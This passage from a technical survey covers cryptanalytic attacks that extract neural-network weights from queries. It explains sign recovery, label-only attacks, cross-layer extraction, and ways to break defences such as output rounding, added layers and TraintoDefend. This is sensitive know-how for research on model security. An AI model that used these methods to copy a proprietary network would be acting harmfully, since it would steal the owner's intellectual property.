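Tang and colleagues describe the combined method as exact recovery in polynomial time. As with raw outputs, this depends on the votes used to remove coefficients, and some of those votes had a confidence of only 0.60. If the attacker cannot recover the next layer's signatures, they have to return to exhaustive search, which none of the tests required.

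### The cosine method

Ito and colleagues also use the angles between the signature and the two normals, but they describe the two sides of the dual point as differing in the variance of the cosine. On the inactive side, the normal is a mixture of other neurons' weight vectors. If its direction is unrelated to the target neuron's, the cosine varies around zero with a variance of about 1/r, where r is the dimension of the space of control.

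On the active side, the normal also contains c·w. The coefficient c can be positive or negative, so the mean stays near zero, but the variance rises by about 1/m if m other neurons are active. The method averages z² − z′² over all dual points of the neuron, and the sign of this average indicates the active side. Larger differences affect the result more than smaller ones, whereas Normal Alignment gives every dual point one vote.

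This simple version works poorly in trained networks because many neurons have similar weight vectors. The mixture on the inactive side then often points in nearly the same direction as the target, which makes the two variances hard to distinguish. Ito and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the layer's input space according to the other neurons' signatures, so that directions many neurons share count for less. If five of those neurons pointed along the first coordinate and one along the second, the correction would divide the first coordinate by √5 and leave the second unchanged. The attacker can compute the correction before knowing any signs, because flipping a neuron's sign does not change it.

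The correction also makes the target's own contribution stand out more, because it leaves the target out of the calculation. In a layer of d neurons with half of them active and r near d/2, the correction roughly doubles the extra variance. The cosine then has a variance of about 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. Assuming independent dual points and normally distributed cosines, the average of z² − z′² over 45 dual points should be three standard errors from zero.

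Ito and colleagues compared the method with boundary walking on a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Both methods used the same 50 dual points per neuron.

| Hidden layer | Neurons tested | Correct with the cosine method | Correct with walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 105 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 85 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 80 |
| 5 | 126 | 123 | 67 |
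| All | 510 | 506 | 337 |

They left out two neurons that never switched. None of the four mistakes had high confidence, and testing whether a normal is a combination of the other neurons' weight vectors corrected all of them. The attacker received error-free dual points, signatures and earlier layers, and the walking method again had access to the network's internal states. Fifty dual points are also far fewer than walking needs, which Carlini and colleagues had estimated at about 100 for the first layer and 1,000 for later ones. The cosine method gets more out of a small sample, but the table does not show how well walking would do with enough dual points.

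### Complete attacks from labels

A complete black-box attack has to recover signatures and signs from its own imperfect measurements. Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration of such an attack to the online version of their paper. The target network has 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. Ito and colleagues dispute how much the demonstration shows about ordinary networks, because Carlini and colleagues constructed the target instead of training it. In each hidden layer, the weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, and the biases make every neuron active for about half of the sampled inputs.

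Ito and colleagues argue that these choices remove the main difficulty of boundary walking. In this network, the attacker can find dual points at which every neuron in the earlier layers is active. A step along the target's weight vector then changes no other neuron in its layer. On the inactive side, the inputs to later layers stay constant until an earlier neuron switches, much as on P's inactive side in the running example. If a later neuron switches first, the attacker must be on the active side. The attacker can therefore deduce the sign from a single dual point, without a vote. In trained networks, weight vectors are not perpendicular, and dual points with all earlier neurons active are hard to find.

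The objection is about what the demonstration implies for other networks, not whether the attack worked on this one. It also comes from researchers who proposed a competing method. Still, the target's design matters a great deal here, because the formula for Normal Alignment predicts almost no wrong votes when weights are nearly perpendicular.

Ito and colleagues claim the first complete black-box attack on trained deep networks using only class labels. Their target networks have 784 inputs, ten outputs, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They trained two on handwritten digits and two on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

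The attack assigns signs in order of confidence and uses each new sign to improve the estimates for the others. It then checks the whole layer against the measured normals. Each normal should be a combination of the weight vectors of the neurons active at the point where it was measured. If reversing a sign reduces the number of violations, the attack reverses it and checks again. To fill in weights that the dual points do not reveal, it searches for better dual points or uses cross-layer extraction, which obtains the missing weights from switching points of the next layer.

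| Training data | Hidden layers | Dual points | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.3 | 64 of 64 | 98.48% |
| Digits | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.6 | 93 of 96 | 99.95% |
| Clothes | 4 | 20,000 | 2^32.3 | 64 of 64 | 100.00% |
| Clothes | 6 | 400,000 | 2^36.6 | 95 of 96 | 99.74% |

The four missing neurons were inactive on at least 99% of random inputs. Collecting the dual points took almost all the queries, about 5 billion for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. Recovering the signs took no queries beyond those for the dual points. Liu and colleagues, who had access to raw outputs, needed only about 180 million queries to recover the signatures of their smaller digit network.

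Ito and colleagues suggest that numerical errors and missing neurons may explain the remaining disagreements. The four-layer digit network has the lowest agreement but no missing hidden neurons, so numerical errors are the more likely cause there. They measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise, and a copy may agree with the original more or less often on real images. The networks are also much narrower than the one they used to test the cosine method with exact data, which has 128 neurons per layer. Nobody has yet reported a complete attack from labels on a trained network of that width.

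## Networks and outputs that hide the switching points

An attack that uses switching points works only if every neuron switches at some input the attacker can reach and the change is visible in the outputs. Some trained networks contain neurons that rarely switch. An owner can also make the outputs less precise or train the network to confuse the attacker.

### Neurons that almost never switch

A neuron that is inactive on every input adds nothing to the output, so a copy of the network can leave it out. A neuron that is always active is harder to handle because it passes its value on to the next layer but has no switching point from which the attacker could read its weights.

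Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, study neurons that come close to these extremes. They call a neuron dead if it is active on at most a small share ε of inputs, and persistent if it is inactive on at most that share. If ε is below 1/N, an attacker with N queries will probably never see the neuron switch.

They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on digits and on pictures of clothes. In each layer, they measured the lowest probability that any neuron was active and the lowest probability that any neuron was inactive. Both fell exponentially with depth. They then collected a million dual points and found that each neuron's share was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is active. This is the chance that two random inputs put the neuron in different states, and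 the search for dual points starts from two random inputs. A neuron that is inactive on one input in a million should therefore yield about 1/250,000 as many dual points as one that is active half the time.

Carlini and colleagues' claim that their hard-label attack runs in polynomial time depends on the attacker being able to find dual points of every neuron efficiently. Ito and colleagues conclude from a trend in trained networks, without a proof, that the number of queries can grow exponentially with depth. The same difficulty arises when the attacker sees raw outputs, because a neuron that never switches along the attacker's search lines produces no kink there. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no always-active neurons after training, but their networks had at most eight hidden layers, and a neuron inactive on one input in a million would not count as always active.

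### What one missing neuron does to the next layer

Suppose that P in the running example had the bias 100 instead of −2, and that R, which adds up the outputs of P and Q, had the bias −105 instead of −3. P is then active on every input near the origin. With q for Q's output, R's value is

(x₁ + 2x₂ + 100) + q − 105 = x₁ + 2x₂ + q − 5.

The attacker finds Q but not P. If it assumes that Q is the only neuron in the layer, R's value can depend only on q, so q should be the same at all of R's critical points. But q is 0 at (0, 2.5), 1.5 at (1.5, 1) and 3 at (2, 0), so no nonzero weight on Q fits.

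One missing neuron causes a smaller error in a wide layer, but more data does not remove that error. Ito and colleagues estimate that, for random weights, layers of width d and half of the neurons active, the angle between the recovered signature and the true one has a sine of at most √(2/d), even with unlimited dual points. For 256 neurons, the error can be up to about five degrees.

One experiment tested the effect of leaving one persistent neuron out of the 15th layer when recovering signatures in the 16th. At width 256, the error was almost zero after three dual points if the 15th layer was complete, but a clear error remained even after 40 if the neuron was missing. With that error, an attack that compares signatures to five decimal places cannot continue.

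### Cross-layer extraction

Ito and colleagues' remedy, cross-layer extraction, takes the missing weights from the boundaries of the next layer. An always-active neuron is a linear function of its layer's inputs. On R's boundary, there is therefore a linear equation that involves both q and the original inputs:

αq + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ = γ.

The attacker can compute q and knows x₁ and x₂, so each critical point of R gives one equation for the coefficients. Their common scale is arbitrary, so let γ be 5. Three points then give

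- 2.5β₂ = 5 at (0, 2.5), where q = 0;
- −β₁ + 3β₂ = 5 at (−1, 3), where q = 0;
- 3α + 2β₁ = 5 at (2, 0), where q = 3.

The solution is α = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2. R's weight on Q is 1, and (1, 2) is P's weight vector times R's weight on P.

The biases 100 and −105 appear only as their sum, −5, so the attacker cannot separate them and does not need to. The copy passes x₁ + 2x₂ to R without a ReLU, gives R the bias −5, and agrees with the original wherever x₁ + 2x₂ is above −100. P's sign does not matter either, because without a ReLU the neuron has no active side, and flipping the signs of its weights can be offset by flipping the sign of R's weight on it.

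Q must be active at some of the three points and inactive at the rest. If all three were on the piece 2x₁ + x₂ = 4, where Q is active, q would equal x₁ − x₂ + 1 at each of them, and the attacker could not separate Q's contribution from P's.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, each neuron in the next layer reveals only a weighted sum of their weight vectors. If the next layer has as many neurons as there are persistent ones, these sums usually span the same space as the original vectors. The copy can use any set of vectors that spans this space, because the next layer's weights can compensate for the choice.

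Grouping the dual points takes more work than before. The outputs of the ordinary neurons are functions of the layer's inputs, so the combined measurements contain fewer independent directions, and two dual points of different neurons usually seem to match. Ito and colleagues mixed a wrong dual point into otherwise correct groups and counted how often their test rejected them. With 64 neurons per layer, it rejected 5.4% of the groups of two, 95.2% of the groups of four and 99.8% of the groups of five. With 256 neurons, it rejected 99.9% of the groups of three. Testing every group of four among 1,000 dual points would take about 41 billion tests, but a group that passes is easy to enlarge one point at a time.

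In a digit-recognition network with 128 neurons per layer, the attack treated four fourth-layer neurons as unrecoverable. The next layer's boundaries gave two clearly independent directions and two that were zero up to rounding, so two of the neurons were persistent and two were dead. The attack then recovered the fifth layer correctly.

This test used error-free dual points. Ito and colleagues later included cross-layer extraction in their complete attack from labels, on networks with 16 neurons per layer. The copy is still wrong on inputs where a supposedly persistent neuron switches off. With ten persistent or dead neurons and ε at one in a million, these are at most one in 100,000 inputs.

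### Rounded outputs

A service can also hide kinks by returning fewer digits. At (2, 0) in the original example, steps of length ε along x₁ give the outputs 9 + 5ε and 9 − 3ε, so the two-sided difference is 2ε. Suppose the service rounds to three decimals:

| Step ε | Returned after the forward step | Returned after the backward step | Two-sided difference | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 9.000 | 9.000 | 0 | 0.00002 |
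| 0.1 | 9.500 | 8.700 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The shorter step makes the kink disappear. In general, rounding outputs to multiples of s changes each output by at most s/2 and the two-sided difference by at most 2s. Dividing by the step ε gives an error of at most 2s/ε, so longer steps help, as they do against ordinary rounding errors.

*Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 MIT course report by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tests this idea by rounding outputs to multiples of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. The 2020 attack succeeded on eight of nine small networks at 64 bits and on none at 32 bits, where the rounding step is about 5·10⁻¹⁰. According to Noman and colleagues, the attack measures slopes with steps of about 10⁻⁶. By the formula above, the error at 32 bits can then reach 10⁻³, which explains the failure because it is a hundred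 times the tolerance for matching signatures.

Rounding the weights instead of the outputs protects much less, because the network is still piecewise linear, only with slightly different weights. The attack worked nearly as well as before when the weights were rounded to as few as 16 bits.

Their adapted attack measures gradients with long steps around each point. It lengthens the step until the output has changed by at least 64 rounding levels, and shortens it if the output at the midpoint is inconsistent with a linear function over the step. At the origin in the example, steps of 0.9 in both directions along x₁ stay inside one linear region. These steps give the slope 3 with an error of at most 0.06, even if the service rounds to one decimal. The differences between neighbouring gradients then give the signatures, as in the earlier attacks.

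| Bits | Mean relative output error | Original attack | Adapted attack, 20-10-1 | Adapted attack, 40-20-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | – | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | – | – | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | about 5·10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | about 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Success here means an average output error below 50%, a loose standard. The best copies had an error of about 10⁻⁴ at 32 bits and still below 10% at 20 bits. The search for signs also takes exponential time, and larger networks tend to have narrower linear regions, which limits the steps the attack can take.

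It is not clear how coarse the rounding has to be. The safe limit is 18 bits in the abstract and 16 in the text, but the attack succeeded once at 16. In a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers, the attack reportedly produced useful copies at 8 bits. The loss of accuracy from rounding seems small, since few users would notice an error of five parts in a million.

The attacks on class labels are a stronger argument against relying on rounding. A rounded output works like a label with very many classes, and each rounding threshold is a decision boundary, like the thresholds at 9 and 18 in the earlier three-class example. Coarser rounding makes the attack take more work, but even a bare label, the coarsest output, depends on the weights.

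### Low-precision arithmetic and noise

Many networks run in 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. Near an output of 9, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 1/128 apart, so a step of 0.001 at (2, 0) may not change the output. Low precision also introduces errors at every layer of the network.

Abad and colleagues tried to improve their estimates with longer steps, as in the adapted attack on rounding. This helps as long as the attacker can tell whether both ends of a step lie in the same linear region. At low precision, their test for this sometimes accepts steps that cross a boundary, and the longer steps then make the estimate worse.

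In 2020, Carlini and colleagues named three promising defences that would easily break their attack: detecting it, adding noise to the computation, and returning only labels. Later attacks have succeeded against small networks that return only labels. An attacker can average out independent noise by repeating queries, but reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many, so attacks that need many correct digits require a very large number of queries.

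### Layers that add misleading boundaries

Chabanne and colleagues proposed inserting small networks between the layers of the original network. Each one approximately copies its input to its output, so the predictions stay mostly the same. But each also contains ReLUs, whose boundaries mix with those of the original network.

An added network that returns its input exactly would not hide the original switching points. For example, a layer whose neurons all have a bias of 100 can compute ReLU(h + 100) − 100, which equals h when h is above −100. Its neurons stay active on ordinary inputs, so they create no kinks there. Chabanne and colleagues found that added boundaries also go unnoticed if they are very close and nearly parallel to the original ones. They therefore train the extra networks to return the input plus random noise, and constrain some parameters, to place the new boundaries among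 the old ones.

Each extra network has four convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. It processes only some of the neurons at the chosen point, which limits the added computation. Chabanne and colleagues report a slight drop in accuracy. They also suggest changing the extra networks from one query to the next. Two nearby queries would then pass through slightly different functions, which would disturb every finite difference.

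If the extra layers stay fixed, however, they are part of the function the attacker wants to copy, and an attack that recovers them along with the original layers still produces a working copy. The defence makes the target deeper and hides its real architecture, but the outputs still carry information about the weights. Four extra layers were a serious obstacle in 2020, when attacks stopped at three hidden layers. Attacks have since reached eight layers, so the added depth is less of a barrier, at least for narrow networks.

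### Training neurons to look alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, present what they call the first defence against this kind of extraction, although the proposal by Chabanne and colleagues is five years older. Their method, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖².

The sum runs over selected pairs of neurons in the same layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore pulls the weight vectors in each pair together while it reduces the prediction error. The owner can apply the penalty to the first layer alone, because the attack must recover that layer before it can reach the others. The defence changes accuracy by less than 1% and adds no computation when the network is in use. The attack succeeded on unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but did not succeed on protected ones within its 48-hour limit.

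Kurian and Aysu argue that similar neurons switch together, so the change in gradient mixes their weights. Their example is two neurons with identical weights a and output coefficients c₁ and c₂. The gradient changes by c₁a + c₂a, which they call an incorrect signature. But this change equals (c₁ + c₂)a, so it gives the correct ratios between the weights. If the neurons also have the same bias, the attacker can merge them without changing the network's function.

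Neurons that are similar but not identical have separate boundaries, and a short step crosses only one of them. Suppose P had a near-copy P′ with weights (1, 2.1) and bias −2. At P's critical point (0, 1), P′ has the value 0.1, so a step along x₂ must be longer than 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048, to switch both. Kurian and Aysu estimate the attacker's chances from the size of the region between the two boundaries, where the neurons are in different states. But an attacker searches for a boundary and then takes tiny steps, so it doesn't need luck to hit this region.

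Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, checked how often neurons switch together. They used six protected digit-recognition networks with 784 inputs and one output, and took steps in 1,571 directions from each critical point. No step of up to about 3·10⁻⁵ switched two first-layer neurons, but 15 of about 1.6 million steps of 10⁻⁴ did.

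The attack had failed at a later stage, when it grouped measurements by neuron. With 784 inputs, its program counted two signatures as a match if ten entries agreed, even if the other 774 differed. TraintoDefend makes such partial agreement common. A single false match merges two whole groups, and in the four networks that Wu and colleagues checked for such merging, the groups for all first-layer neurons had merged into one.

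Their replacement rule, SimBreak, compares all shared entries at once. For two measured vectors u and v, it finds the factor λ that brings λv closest to u and checks the remaining difference. For u = (2, 4) from P and v = (1, 2.1) from P′, the best factor is about 1.92, which leaves a difference of about 2% of u's length, far more than the measurement error. SimBreak then applies the same factor to the biases to tell parallel boundaries apart. In the earlier three-neuron example, this bias check would distinguish P from the piece of R's boundary with the same weight ratios.

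| Hidden layers | Steps of 10⁻³ that switched several neurons | False matches under the old rule | Relative weight error with SimBreak | Critical points used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 0.6% | 83 | 2^−24.0 | 27 |
| 16, 16 | 0.2% | 337 | 2^−23.8 | 52 |
| three of 16 | 0.006% | – | 2^−23.8 | 50 |
| eight of 16 | 0.05% | – | 2^−24.0 | 56 |
| 32, 32 | 1.5% | 12,338 | 2^−23.7 | 97 |
| 64, 64 | 3.4% | 50,074 | 2^−22.3 | 200 |

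In all six networks, the old rule recovered none of the first-layer signatures and SimBreak recovered all of them. Unprotected networks with two hidden layers of the same widths produced no false matches, so the defence caused the old rule's failure, though not in the way its designers thought.

Wu and colleagues report results only for recovering first-layer signatures from raw outputs, so their experiments do not show how much similar weights affect sign recovery. Similar weights could make signs harder to recover because they lead to wrong votes in the neuron wiggle and make SOE more sensitive to measurement errors.

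### Smooth activation functions

Smooth activation functions produce no kinks, but many are almost linear outside a narrow range. For example, SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) has a slope within 0.001 of zero at z = −10 and within 0.001 of one at z = 10.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to recover weights and biases from networks with SiLU, GELU, SELU, sigmoid and other activations. Nanyang Technological University's 2025 announcement of a talk with the same title calls the attack the first universal one for functions that become nearly linear outside narrow ranges.

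For SiLU and GELU, the gradients on the two sides of the nonlinear range differ by nearly c·w, which is the difference at a ReLU kink. The steps must be long enough to cross this range, which makes it harder to avoid other neurons. For a sigmoid, the slope is close to zero on both sides, so comparing these gradients is not enough.

The sign ambiguity also carries over to some of these functions. SiLU and GELU both satisfy

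s(z) − s(−z) = z,

the identity behind the ambiguity proof for ReLU. If the rest of the network is affine over the range of the measurements, they fit both signs equally well. SELU is curved only for negative z, so precise measurements around one neuron's transition can reveal its sign. For a sigmoid, s(z) = 1 − s(−z), so reversing a neuron and its outgoing weights changes only a constant. The next layer's biases can absorb this constant, and the sign therefore does not matter, as with tanh.

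### Other architectures

Most results concern fully connected networks, in which each neuron has a separate weight for every output of the previous layer. Convolutional networks for images reuse weights across positions and often contain max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), max-pooling also creates kinks where two values are equal. The change of gradient there gives the difference between two weight vectors instead of a single weight vector.

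In 2024, *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* presented an attack on networks running on a microcontroller. The attack uses side-channel measurements (physical traces of the computation, such as power consumption) to split the network into linear parts, then recovers the weights of each part from labels. An attacker who can only send queries over the internet does not have these measurements.

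Research on other architectures grew quickly in 2026. Wu and colleagues cite work from that year on convolutional networks with and without max-pooling, graph neural networks with only labels available, and multi-head softmax attention. Attention, the central component of current language models, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so its output is not piecewise linear even if every activation function is a ReLU.

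### Standing assumptions and scale

Later work has relaxed several assumptions of the 2020 attack, but usually one at a time. Ito and colleagues' complete attack on trained networks uses only labels, but it still assumes a known architecture, arbitrary real-valued inputs, precise arithmetic and fully connected ReLU layers.

The assumption about inputs is hard to drop. If a service accepts only 8-bit pixels, scaled to the range from 0 to 1, the smallest possible step is about 0.004, so the attacker can't place an input exactly on a boundary. Precision could also become a problem in larger networks because rounding errors accumulate. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect the number of bits an attack needs to grow only polynomially with the size of the network, but the owner of a deployed network chooses the precision it runs at.

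The table compares some of the largest networks in these experiments. The parameter counts for the two deeper complete attacks follow from the layer widths.

| Access | Hidden layers | Parameters | What the attacker received besides the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | one of 128 | 100,480 | the architecture |
| Raw outputs | eight of 8 | about 25,000 | the architecture |
| Raw outputs, signs only | eight of 256 | about 1.25 million | all signatures |
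| Labels | six of 16 | about 14,000 | the architecture |
| Labels | three of 256, one of 64 | 935,370 | normals and switches computed from the true parameters |

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million parameters, some 250 times as many as the largest of the table's networks that an attacker copied using only queries. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, about 1.7 million times as many as that network. Language models are also harder to probe because their users submit text rather than real numbers, so they cannot make the small changes to the input that finite differences and boundary searches require.
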